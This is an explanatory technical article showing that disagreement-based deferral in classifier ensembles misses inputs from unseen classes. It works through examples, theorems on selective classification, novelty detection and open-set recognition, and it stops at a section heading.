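# Unseen classes that disagreement-based deferral assigns confidently to a wrong label

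## Unseen classes, disagreement and novelty

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose we train one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then show it a capital letter "I". The correct answer is that no digit fits, but the classifier can only return a label from 0 to 9. It will very probably return "1", and it may assign that label a high probability.

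One common safeguard is to train several classifiers for the same task and send an input to a person whenever their answers differ. This can fail when classifiers trained only on digits are given the letter "I". They have all learned from the same images that an upright stroke is a "1", so they agree and the person never sees the letter. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested this with letters from a second collection, and their networks agreed most on "I".

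The ten digits in this example are known classes, meaning classes with labelled examples in the training data. The letter "I" is an unseen class: it turns up in use, but the training data held no example of it and no label for it. The full list of answers a model is able to give is its label space. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which compares neural networks as models of human digit recognition, points out that many networks operate on the assumption that each image has exactly one correct class. That assumption sits in the arithmetic of the last step. The network computes a score $a_k$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities,

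$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},$$

and these always sum to one. Whatever probability does not go to "1" goes to some other digit. The nearest thing to "none of these" would be 0.1 for each of the ten, and nothing in the training pushes the network towards that answer for letters, because the training contains no letters.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default. Each network starts from different random numbers and works through the whole training set in a different random order, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. (The older way to make members differ is to train each on its own random resample of the data. That made results worse in their experiments, and such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.)

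A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all functions it could end up with, and the ones that fit the training data are the data-consistent hypotheses. There are usually a great many of these, and an ensemble is a small sample of them. When the members disagree about an input, the training data have not settled the answer, so it makes sense to ask someone. This is disagreement-based deferral, and the uncertainty it responds to, about which hypothesis is right, is called epistemic uncertainty. The rule has guarantees in some settings, but they assume realizability, meaning that the true function is in the hypothesis space. That assumption fails when a classifier that can return only digits is shown an "I", because every answer it can give is wrong.

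### Two reasons to decline a case

A model that may decline to answer has a "reject option". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey such models in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They describe each as a predictor that proposes a label and a rejector that either releases the label or withholds it. They give two reasons for withholding a label. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the learned function does not match the true one, typically because classes overlap there, as carelessly written 4s and 9s do. Novelty rejection is for inputs too dissimilar to anything in the training data.

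Ambiguity rejection goes back to work on character recognition. Chow (1957) treated the task as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings, and assumed that the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise were known. In a 1970 article, which later surveys treat as the founding text, Chow set out the optimum rejection rule and the trade-off between errors and rejections. In current notation, the rule accepts the most probable label if its probability is at least $1 - C_r$, where $C_r$ is the cost of a rejection relative to an error, and otherwise rejects. With ten labels, the top probability is always at least 0.1, so the rule never rejects if $C_r$ is above 0.9.

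Novelty rejection has a separate line of descent, and the usual reference is a 1993 article by Dubuisson and Masson, under the name "distance rejection". Dubuisson later helped to apply it to cars. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, state flatly that ambiguity rejection cannot detect unknown classes. The reason is visible in Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of class $\omega_i$ for an input $x$ as

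$$P(\omega_i \mid x) = \frac{f(x \mid \omega_i)\,P(\omega_i)}{\sum_j f(x \mid \omega_j)\,P(\omega_j)}.$$

Here $f(x \mid \omega_i)$ is the density of class $i$ at $x$, roughly how common inputs like $x$ are within that class. Because the probability is a ratio, it can be high even for an input that is very untypical of every class. For example, if two classes are equally common and an input far from both has density $10^{-9}$ under the first and $10^{-12}$ under the second, the rule gives the first a probability of 0.999. Distance rejection instead rejects an input when the denominator falls below a threshold $C_D$. In this example the denominator is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. Boatas and colleagues set $C_r$ at 0.3 and $C_D$ at 0.02, so the input would pass their ambiguity test and fail their distance test.

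Their application shows how a class can end up without data. A car must detect when its catalytic converter has aged so far that emissions exceed the legal limit. Ageing a converter takes long runs on an engine bench, so the engineers had measurements from only two, a fresh one and one aged to the limit, and no data for any state in between. They preferred rejecting converters in those intermediate states to calling them good. They also marked out two zones, one short of the "bad" cluster and one beyond it, where they had a fair idea of what a rejected measurement meant. They had not yet measured the false-alarm rate.

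Researchers classify these cases differently, and an unseen class fits none of their schemes neatly. Hendrickx and colleagues count it as ambiguity when the true function lies outside the hypothesis space, as when a straight line is used to model a curved boundary. An unseen class also puts the true function outside that space, but it need not create a region where known classes overlap. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, tie ambiguity rejection to randomness that no amount of data removes, and novelty rejection to epistemic uncertainty. Ensemble disagreement also measures epistemic uncertainty, but it is only a partial test for novelty.

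Conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels at a chosen error rate, can distinguish novelty from ambiguity. With two classes, *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats an empty set as novelty rejection, a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection, and a set with one label as an answer. If an input from an unseen class looked like exactly one known class, the set would contain one label and the system would accept it.

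### A score for disagreement and a score for novelty

To compare the two tests, each needs a number. The disagreement score uses entropy, which measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread: it is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels have half each. With $M$ models, $p_m$ the prediction of model $m$, and $\bar p$ the average prediction,

$$D(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

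The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the members. Here are four simplified cases for five networks, with "1" and "7" as the only possible labels.

| Probability each network gives to "1" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 from all five | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.95 from four, 0.60 from one | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
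| 0.95 from three, 0.05 from two | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 from all five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the doubt that all the members share. In the last row every network is undecided in the same way, so the score is 0. An "I" can produce outputs like those in the first row. In the second row all five networks still choose "1", so a rule that compares only their chosen labels would detect no disagreement, but the score is slightly above 0. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the members' divergences from their average, which equals $M$ times this score. Much of their evidence concerns a different quantity, the entropy of the average alone, which is high in the last row even though the members agree.

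The novelty score ignores the label and asks how far the input lies from the training data. The distance is measured in features, the numbers a network computes from an input just before it chooses a label. Take the features $z$ of the new input, the mean $\mu_k$ of the features of each known class, and the spread $\sigma_k$ of that class around its mean:

$$N(x) = \min_k \frac{\lVert z - \mu_k \rVert}{\sigma_k}.$$

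Suppose there is a single feature, and the "1"s have mean 4 and spread 0.5, while the "0"s have mean 10 and spread 2. An input at 6 is nearer to the "1"s in plain distance, but it is four spreads from them and only two from the "0"s, so its score is 2. An input at 4.2 scores 0.4 and looks ordinary, even if it belongs to an unseen class. A fuller version, the Mahalanobis distance, allows the spread to differ by direction. *A belief classification rule for imprecise data* uses that distance to each class centre, and treats objects too far from the others as outliers. Novelty detection means flagging an input because it is unlike the training inputs, whatever label the models give it. Distances of this kind are one way to do it, and Ruggieri and Pugnana also list density estimates and networks that reconstruct the input.

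### Inductive ambiguity and the tank classifier

In AI safety, the idea of deferring on disagreement is called "inductive ambiguity identification", a name from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) list it first among eight problems in a later MIRI research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The task is to build systems that detect when the training data leave the classification of a new case highly underdetermined and then notify their operators. Taylor and colleagues sought guarantees that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes at all, and they judged a 95% rate of correct answers insufficient.

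Their example is an old story that they call a parable, and it circulates in more than one version. The US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. Every Soviet tank was photographed in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, and the network had learned to measure brightness. The data fit two hypotheses, that the classes differ by tank or by brightness. A good system would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for help. An active learner, a system that chooses which examples a person should label, could find out which hypothesis is right by asking for the label of one American tank in the sun.

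MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Taylor, describes disagreement-based deferral in its simplest form. The system draws four boundaries on a plane, each of which correctly separates four points labelled positive from four labelled negative. When a new point falls on the positive side of some boundaries and the negative side of others, the system asks a person for the label, and the answer eliminates some of the boundaries.

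Disagreement can handle the tank story if the ensemble contains both the hypothesis about light and the hypothesis about tanks. For a Soviet tank under cloud, the first gives "American" and the second gives "Soviet". But for a British tank under cloud, similar in build to the American ones, both give "American", the second because that is the nearer of its two labels. The hypotheses agree, so the system sends no query and assigns the wrong label. The talk's other example is a classifier trained on house cats and dogs that meets a wild cat. Unlike the British tank, the wild cat has a correct label on the list, "cat", so at least one data-consistent hypothesis can be right.

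Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the same problem, includes conservatism among its possible approaches. Conservatism means drawing a much narrower boundary around the training examples, which would exclude a British tank that differed enough from the American ones. This is effectively novelty detection.

### Open-set recognition and how to measure a detector

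Outside AI safety, the closest research field to this problem is open-set recognition. In an ordinary, closed-set test of a classifier, every image belongs to a known class. In an open-set test, some images belong to unseen classes, and the system has to label images from known classes correctly and refuse the rest. Researchers usually create the unseen classes by withholding some categories from training or by borrowing images from a different collection. The choice matters a great deal because it can affect whether the unseen classes are near, meaning they closely resemble a known class as "I" resembles "1", or far, meaning they do not.

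Adding an eleventh label for "other" is an obvious remedy, but it may not work for classes that were absent from training. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) tests this remedy with notMNIST, a set of 18,724 images of the letters A to J in the same 28-by-28 format as the digits. The paper gives 10,000 of the letters a "dustbin" label during training and keeps the rest for testing, so letters are no longer an unseen class. One network in *Controversial stimuli* was trained with diverse non-digit images, and it still detected digits in synthetic images that people could not recognise as anything.

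Two metrics summarise how well a score separates unseen classes from known ones. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen unseen-class input as more suspect than a randomly chosen known-class input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The FPR@95 is the share of unseen-class inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. Lower is better. At that threshold, 5% of known-class inputs go to a person, which is 500 digits on the MNIST test set.

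AUROC and FPR@95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Suppose 80% of the unseen-class inputs are far and score higher than every known-class input, while the other 20% are near and have scores distributed exactly like those of the known classes. The AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which seems respectable. The FPR@95 is 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%, and all the unseen-class inputs that the detector accepts as known are near ones, on which it does no better than chance.

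### Agreement and familiarity together

With a threshold on each score, every input falls into one of four groups.

| | Familiar (low novelty score) | Unfamiliar (high novelty score) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models agree** | An ordinary "7", or an "I" that passes for a "1". Neither test flags it. | An odd shape that all five networks call "5". Only novelty detection flags it. |
| **Models disagree** | A digit halfway between 4 and 9. Only disagreement flags it. | A scrawl that gets several different answers. Both tests flag it. |

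Unseen classes can fall in any of the four cells. Disagreement-based deferral handles those in the bottom row but misses those in the top row, where the models agree. In the top-right cell, a novelty test flags the inputs that the ensemble misses. In the top-left cell, nothing flags the wrong label. Which column an unseen class falls in depends on the features. A network trained only to tell digits apart may have discarded the details that would distinguish a letter, such as the serifs on an "I".

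## What agreement guarantees, and the assumption an unseen class breaks

Agreement among models can prove that a label is correct if the hypothesis class contains the true labeling function (realizability) and the training labels contain no errors. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyses a rule for this setting called the consistent selective strategy. The learner labels a new input only if every hypothesis consistent with the training data gives it the same label, and otherwise rejects the input.

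This rule provably never errs. In the proof, $F$ is the hypothesis space, $f^*$ is the true function and $V$ is the set of hypotheses consistent with the data.

1. $f^*$ is in $F$, by realizability.
2. $f^*$ produced the training labels, so it fits all of them and is therefore in $V$.
3. If every member of $V$ gives the input $x$ the same label, then $f^*$ gives it that label too, so the label is correct.

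By this argument, if the hypotheses agree on an input, their shared answer is correct no matter how far the input is from the training data.

No rule that is guaranteed never to err answers more inputs than disagreement-based deferral. Suppose another rule answers some input $x_0$ on which two data-consistent hypotheses, $h_1$ and $h_2$, differ, and its answer matches $h_1$. The training data would be the same if $h_2$ were true, and the answer would then be wrong. A rule that is guaranteed never to err must therefore defer on $x_0$.

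The price of certainty is the share of inputs that the rule refuses. With a finite hypothesis space and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule answers at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

of the inputs that come from the same source as the training data. With 100 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$ that is 99.3%. Infinite hypothesis spaces can be much worse. The authors construct a case with straight-line classifiers, where the inputs lie on two facing arcs, in which the rule refuses practically everything however many examples it has.

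*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) applies the same idea to a learner that can ask questions. At each step an adversary picks an input, and the learner must either answer accurately or say that it does not know and then receive the correct answer. The paper's enumeration algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses consistent with every correct answer received so far. It answers when they agree and asks when they differ. Each reply eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with $|H|$ hypotheses it asks at most $|H|-1$ questions.

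One of their examples shows that agreement can extend to inputs the learner has never seen. A traveller crosses a network in which the cost of each edge is a weighted sum of three numbers attached to it, and the traveller does not know the weights. An edge marked [1,1,1] has cost 3 and one marked [1,0,0] has cost 1. The traveller has never crossed an edge marked [0,1,1], but its cost must be 2, because [0,1,1] is the first vector minus the second and every set of weights that fits the data gives the same result. The data do not determine the cost of [0,0,1], so that edge is worth trying.

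The guarantee from Li and colleagues holds even when an adversary chooses any inputs it likes, as long as the true function is in the hypothesis space. The forum post *Open-Category Classification* is therefore wrong to object that this framework requires independent data from a fixed distribution.

### Where the proof fails

Let $Y$ be the label space and $u$ an unseen class, so $u$ is not in $Y$. Every hypothesis in $F$ returns a member of $Y$, but the true function returns $u$ for some inputs. The true function is therefore not in $F$, and step 1 is false. Step 2 also fails because $V$ contains only members of $F$, even though the true function fits every training example, none of which belongs to $u$. Step 3 then shows only that the hypotheses agree with one another.

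The problem does not show up in the training data. One of the hypotheses may match the true function on all known-class inputs, and it will then make no errors in training or on a test set of known classes. But whenever the rule answers an input from $u$, the answer is wrong. Suppose that 1% of inputs in use come from unseen classes, and that the hypotheses agree on 80% of those and on 98% of known-class inputs. Although the rule's proven error rate is zero, about 0.8% of its answers are then wrong.

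The enumeration algorithm can detect that the truth lies outside its hypothesis space, because a reply that contradicts every remaining hypothesis leaves its list empty. But it gets replies only when it asks, and it asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, one patron of a bar starts fights and another, if present, prevents them, and the learner must predict whether a given group will fight. Suppose the patrons are Ann, Bob and Cy, and there is a fight when Ann comes alone but not when she comes with Bob. The only hypothesis left is that Ann starts fights and Bob prevents them, so the algorithm never asks again. If Cy also starts fights, it will wrongly predict no fight every time Cy comes alone. Li and colleagues note that the limit on questions should hold even when the true function is outside the hypothesis space, although the answers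 may then be inaccurate.

A weaker guarantee is possible without realizability. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener keep every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest, and answer only where all of these agree. They prove that, under certain conditions on the problem, the error on the answered inputs equals that of the best hypothesis in the space with high probability. This doesn't help with an unseen class, because the best hypothesis mislabels every input from it.

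An ensemble also departs from the theorem because it holds only a handful of data-consistent hypotheses, and the theorem needs all of them. Take four training points, with class A at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) and class B at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and let the hypotheses be straight boundaries. The lines $x = y$ and $x = 0$ both separate the classes, but the first puts the point (3, 6) on A's side and the second puts it on B's side. The full rule would therefore refuse (3, 6). Five trained models might all have boundaries close to the vertical line, and they would then agree on B. However, every separating line puts (2.5, 0.5) and (100, 0) on B's side, so if either point belongs to an unseen class, even the full rule gets it wrong.

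### Three members and four points

A slightly more realistic version has random data. Let classes A and B be equally common, each a round cloud of points, normally distributed with variance 1 in each direction, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). By Bayes' rule the logit for B, meaning the logarithm of the odds in its favour, is half the difference between the squared distances to the two centres:

$$\tfrac12\left[(x+2)^2 + y^2\right] - \tfrac12\left[(x-2)^2 + y^2\right] = 4x.$$

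The height $y$ cancels out because it carries no information about which of the two classes a point belongs to. Suppose an ensemble has three members. One has exactly this logit, $4x$, and the other two have small estimation errors, with logits $3.6x - 0.3y$ and $4.4x + 0.3y$. A logit $s$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

| Point | Logits for B | Probabilities of B | Disagreement score (bits) |
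|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 12, 9, 15 | all above 0.9998 | below 0.0001 |
| (2.5, 0.5) | 10, 8.85, 11.15 | all above 0.9998 | below 0.0001 |
| (0, 6) | 0, −1.8, 1.8 | 0.50, 0.14, 0.86 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1) | 0, −0.3, 0.3 | 0.50, 0.43, 0.57 | 0.01 |

Every member gives the first two points the same confident answer, although (2.5, 0.5) is less than one standard deviation from the centre of B and (3, 6) is about six. At (0, 6), the small errors in the weights on $y$ have a large enough effect to make the members disagree. At (0, 1), all three members are undecided, which is ordinary ambiguity.

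Suppose the system defers whenever its three members do not all choose the same label, and it now receives inputs from unseen classes, each a cloud of the same shape. It defers about 0.7% of inputs from A and B, the classes it was trained on. The rate is no higher for an unseen class centred at (3, 6), at about 0.6%, or for one centred at (2.5, 0.5), at about 0.2%. Even when the unseen class is centred at (0, 6), directly above the boundary, the system defers only 35% of it and gives the rest a single wrong label.

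### Decision regions have no outer edge

In this example the members disagree only inside two narrow wedges, one above the origin and one below, which take up about 5% of all directions. In the other 95% the members agree at any distance from the origin. For example, along the direction of (3, 6) the three logits grow in the ratio 4 : 3 : 5, so all three probabilities approach 1. According to *Open-Category Classification*, a straight boundary cuts the entire input space into two parts that are far too large for the data they are supposed to describe.

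Neural networks can behave in the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks whose units output zero for a negative signal and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. Start at the origin and walk in a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions, and none of them has dents or holes, the walk eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on the scores change at constant rates, and the label whose score rises fastest pulls ahead without limit. If $a_k(tx)$ is the score of label $k$ after walking $t$ times as far as $x$, then for almost every direction $x$ there is some label $k$ with

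$$\frac{e^{a_k(tx)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(tx)}} \to 1 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The proof needs one mild condition, that no two labels have scores with identical slopes in the same region.

This theorem explains why a threshold on confidence does not catch remote inputs, but it does not fully explain the letter "I". Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image cannot lie arbitrarily far out, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem also concerns one network at a time and does not establish whether several networks pick the same label. Far out along a given line, each member of an ensemble becomes nearly certain of some label, so the members will usually either all agree or confidently disagree.

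This behaviour depends on the type of model. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training points, approaches equal probabilities for all labels as the input moves away from those points. With ten labels and plausible settings (a width parameter of 1 and a total weight difference between labels of at most 100), every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 when the nearest training point is at least 2.7 units away. They also train ordinary networks to give equal probabilities on noise images, which lowers confidence on noise and on some unrelated image collections.

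### The same data, the same features

Training rewards a network only for separating the known classes. In the worked example, $y$ doesn't help tell A from B, so every well-trained member gives it a weight near zero, even though only $y$ would distinguish a class centred at (2, 6) from B. Serifs may play the same role for digits. Networks that start from different random numbers still train on the same images with the same objective, so it is reasonable to expect them to keep and discard much the same details.

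No theorem here covers features directly, but there is a related result about predictions. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ that predict a number, trained on separate samples from the same source. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be their mean squared errors, $E_{\text{avg}}$ the mean squared error of a model that averages the two, and $D$ the mean squared difference between their predictions. Then $D$ is four times the improvement that averaging brings:

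$$D = 4\left(\frac{E_1 + E_2}{2} - E_{\text{avg}}\right).$$

If both models have an error of 0.20 and their average has an error of 0.19, $D$ is 0.04. So if averaging two models hardly improves on either, their predictions must be close. Eaton and colleagues use this to show that independently trained models come to agree under several common training methods, including training neural networks with a search over architectures.

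The argument does not require the models to be accurate. In one example, nearly all the models in a pool of candidates are useless and a rare one is perfect. Two learners each draw a modest number of candidates and combine them. Both will almost certainly miss the perfect one, and their predictions will be close to each other and badly wrong. The bound is an average over inputs from the training source, so it does not prove that models agree on an unseen class. It does show that agreement can come from a shared training procedure even when neither model is accurate.

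### More data from the known classes

Suppose the three members of the worked example differ because each was fitted to its own sample of points. A hundred times as much data would shrink their errors about tenfold, giving logits of roughly $4x$, $3.96x - 0.03y$ and $4.04x + 0.03y$. At (0, 6) the probabilities of B would then be 0.50, 0.46 and 0.54. The one remote point that the ensemble had flagged would look like an ordinary ambiguous case between A and B, and the wedges of disagreement would be a tenth as wide. The members would have learned more about A and B but nothing about what lies at (0, 6).

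Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version of this, the collapse theorem, for predictors trained across many problems of the same kind. The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the best possible predictor is unique and the models can represent it. Second, with enough training, every member converges to it whatever its random seed. Third, the measure of disagreement is bounded, varies continuously with the predictions, and is zero when all members are identical. Because the members converge to the same function, expected disagreement tends to zero as training continues, for an ensemble of any size, while the true epistemic uncertainty is a property of the problem and does not change.

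Young's test case has two kinds of input. For the first, the label is a fair coin flip. For the second, the label matches a hidden bit nine times out of ten. The data given to the predictor come only from the first kind and contain no information about the hidden bit, so the epistemic uncertainty for the second kind stays at 0.368 nats (0.53 bits) however many examples there are. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, their disagreement score fell from 0.231 nats after 10 units of training to 0.00035 after 30,000. The trained members all gave the same uncertain prediction, whereas in an ensemble that represented the uncertainty properly, half the members would predict as if the bit were 0 and half as if it were 1.

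The parallel with unseen classes is only partial. Young's missing label is in the label set, and the members end up agreeing on a 50-50 prediction, which a confidence test would still catch. The theorem also does not describe an ordinary ensemble, whose members all train on one fixed dataset.

For that case Young has a separate result about linear models with more weights than examples. Each member starts from random weights with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and trains until it fits the data exactly. The variance of the members' predictions at an input $x$ is then

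$$\sigma_0^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. Disagreement therefore depends on an arbitrary choice, the scale of the starting weights. It also vanishes for any input that is a combination of training inputs, whatever class it comes from. In Young's experiment there are 60 weights and 20 examples, which leaves 40 directions in which the members can differ. With 60 independent examples none would be left, and the members would agree about every input there is.

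Collecting more of the same data therefore does not help, and Young shows that in some cases it increases the true uncertainty about the missing region. A few examples from that region would help, but they are hard to get if the region is rare. When a share $\eta$ of the data comes from the region, a dataset with far fewer than $1/\eta$ examples is practically useless for this. For example, a class that makes up one input in 10,000 will probably be absent from a random sample of 1,000.

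### Agreement as an estimate of accuracy

Agreement is also used to estimate accuracy, and a missing label causes the same problem there. Measuring accuracy takes labelled examples, but measuring how often two models agree does not. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement often predicts accuracy. They compared the accuracy of hundreds of networks on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data, such as photographs with artificial fog. On many shifts, the points fall on a straight line after both axes are rescaled. Agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, falls on nearly the same line. On a set of satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. One can therefore find the line from unlabelled data and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar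 data. Where the pattern held, the estimates were within about 2 percentage points on average.

Every model's accuracy on an unseen class is zero, because no model can return the right label. Agreement can still be anything from 0 to 100%, so it is no evidence of accuracy. A mixture of known and unseen classes is more misleading. Suppose 20% of a new dataset comes from unseen classes. Two models are each 95% accurate on the rest and agree on 95% of it, and they agree on 90% of the unseen part. Overall, they agree on 94% of the dataset, but each is only 76% accurate.

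The standard tests cannot reveal this failure. *ODP-Bench* (2025), by Yu, Li and colleagues, compares ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The agreement method is among the best. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true accuracies is 0.991 on one set of corrupted images and 0.973 on ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects from odd angles. But only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories are also in the training data, and Yu and colleagues remove the other 200 before scoring, along with one category of another dataset. This is sensible for studying shifts in the appearance of known classes, but it removes the inputs on which agreement would mislead.

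The method can fail even without unseen classes. On tissue images from different hospitals, the rank correlation was −0.637, so the models it ranked higher tended to be less accurate. Baek and colleagues had found no clear line on that dataset, and they suggest plotting agreement first and trusting the estimate only if a line appears. An unseen class may not change that plot much if most models assign it to the same wrong label.

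### Adding "none of these" to the label space

When the correct label is missing from the list, one repair is to give every hypothesis an extra possible output, "none of these". The true function can then be in the hypothesis space, so the three-step proof is valid again. But no training example has the new label, so the training data can't be used to reject a hypothesis for using it too much or too little.

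If "none of these" may cover any set of inputs, the rule never answers outside the training set. For any data-consistent hypothesis $h$ that labels a new input $x$ as "1", there is a second hypothesis that is identical to $h$ except that it labels $x$ as "none of these". The second hypothesis also fits the training data, because $x$ was not in them. The two disagree about $x$, so the rule defers. The same construction works for every new input, even if $h$ was the only hypothesis to begin with.

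Li and colleagues' simplest learner, the memorization algorithm, behaves this way. It outputs "I don't know" the first time it sees each input and afterwards repeats the answer it was given. This is reasonable when there are few possible inputs, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible 28-by-28 images with 256 shades of grey.

So the hypotheses need some restriction on where the new label may go. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and each hypothesis is an interval, with the known class inside it and "none of these" outside. The training examples are at 3.1, 4.0, 4.6 and 5.2. Every interval that fits them contains everything from 3.1 to 5.2, so the hypotheses agree there and the rule assigns the known class. Some of these intervals include 5.3 and others don't, so the hypotheses disagree there and the rule defers. The same is true at 50 and at 5,000. If we also know that no interval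 is longer than 3, all the hypotheses that fit the examples give "none of these" below 2.2 and above 6.1.

Disagreement acts as novelty detection here. The rule defers on an input outside the range of the training examples and rejects it if it is far enough away. By contrast, hypotheses with a single cut-off between two known classes and no third label agree on every input beyond the outermost examples, however far away.

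The repair makes the rule refuse some inputs from the known class. With $n$ random examples of that class, the chance that the next one falls outside their range is $2/(n+1)$, or 0.2% for 999 examples. With 100 independent features and an interval for each, an input must be in range on all of them, so the rule refuses about 18% of known-class inputs.

The repair also fails when an unseen class lies inside the range of a known one. Suppose the inputs at exactly 4.3 belong to an unseen class. The known class is then an interval with a hole in it, so the true function is again outside the hypothesis space, and every hypothesis labels 4.3 as the known class. In the two-class example, drawing a box around the training points of B would make the rule defer at (3, 6) but still answer "B" at (2.5, 0.5). Allowing hypotheses with holes anywhere brings back the first problem, in which the rule does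 not answer on any new input.

*Open-Category Classification* proposes choosing one cautious hypothesis instead of comparing many. Its training objective penalises the share of the input space that receives a known label, which favours the smallest simple region that contains the training examples. The post argues that one cannot simply train a network to recognise the unknown, because the unknown is not a compact class. Nobody can enumerate all images to measure the penalty, so the post suggests approximations but does not test them. A point at 4.3 would be inside the smallest region too.

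## What novelty detection can and cannot guarantee about unseen classes

Open-set recognition formalises the idea of penalising a classifier for how much space it assigns to a class. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. A raccoon that falls on the dog side gets the label "dog", however far it is from every dog in the training data.

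Open space, in their terms, is the region far from known data. The open space risk of a classifier is the fraction of the space it claims for a class that is open:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, $S_O$ is a large ball containing all the training examples of the class, and $O$ is the part of the ball far from those examples. Scheirer and colleagues choose the classifier that minimises $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ is its weight.

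In the two-class example of the previous section, the best boundary assigns everything to the right of the vertical axis to class B. If a point counts as near B when it lies inside the circle around (2, 0) that holds 95% of the class, the open space risk of label B is 0.89 for a ball of radius 10 around the origin and 0.999 for a radius of 100. A classifier that assigned B only inside the circle would have a risk of zero. The risk therefore depends on the size of the ball and the meaning of "far", and the data do not determine either.

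Scheirer and colleagues reduce the risk by adding a second plane, so that "dog" covers a slab between two planes instead of half the space. The slab still extends infinitely in the other directions. For example, if label B covered only the strip between $x = 0$ and $x = 4.5$, it would still include the point (3, 6).

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, limit the claimed region in every direction and measure distance in a network's own scores instead of in pixels. Their OpenMax layer takes the network's scores for its 1,000 labels, before they become probabilities, and compares them with the average scores of correctly classified training images from each of the leading classes. The further the input is from a class's average, the more of that class's score OpenMax moves to an additional "unknown" label. They prove that a threshold on the result controls open space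 risk in that space of scores. In a test with 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unseen categories and 15,000 artificial images built to fool networks, OpenMax got 3,450 more right than a threshold on the ordinary probabilities did. But the proof concerns distance, and Bendale and Boult say OpenMax will probably not reject an unseen class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another kind of shark.

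### Distances in the worked example

The same gap appears in the two-class example. For a round cloud with variance 1, the squared distance from the centre is below 5.99 for 95% of the points, so a simple novelty test flags any input whose squared distance to the nearer centre is above 5.99. The four test points have these squared distances:

- (3, 6): 37
- (2.5, 0.5): 0.5
- (0, 6): 40
- (0, 1): 5

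The novelty test flags (3, 6), which the ensemble confidently and unanimously labeled "B", and also flags (0, 6). It passes (0, 1), which lies between the known classes and is no more unusual than many of their members. Both the test and the ensemble pass (2.5, 0.5), so if that point belongs to an unseen class, both safeguards miss it.

The share of an unseen class that the test flags depends on where the class lies. The test flags about 4% of inputs from A and B. If an unseen class is a cloud of the same shape, the test flags more than 99.9% of it when the cloud is centred at (3, 6) or (0, 6), but about 9% when it is centred at (2.5, 0.5).

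These results assume that the test can use both coordinates. If a network's features retain only $x$, the squared distance of (3, 6) from the centre of B falls from 37 to 1. This is below the 95% threshold of 3.84 for a single coordinate, so the novelty test passes (3, 6) too.

### A catch-all class

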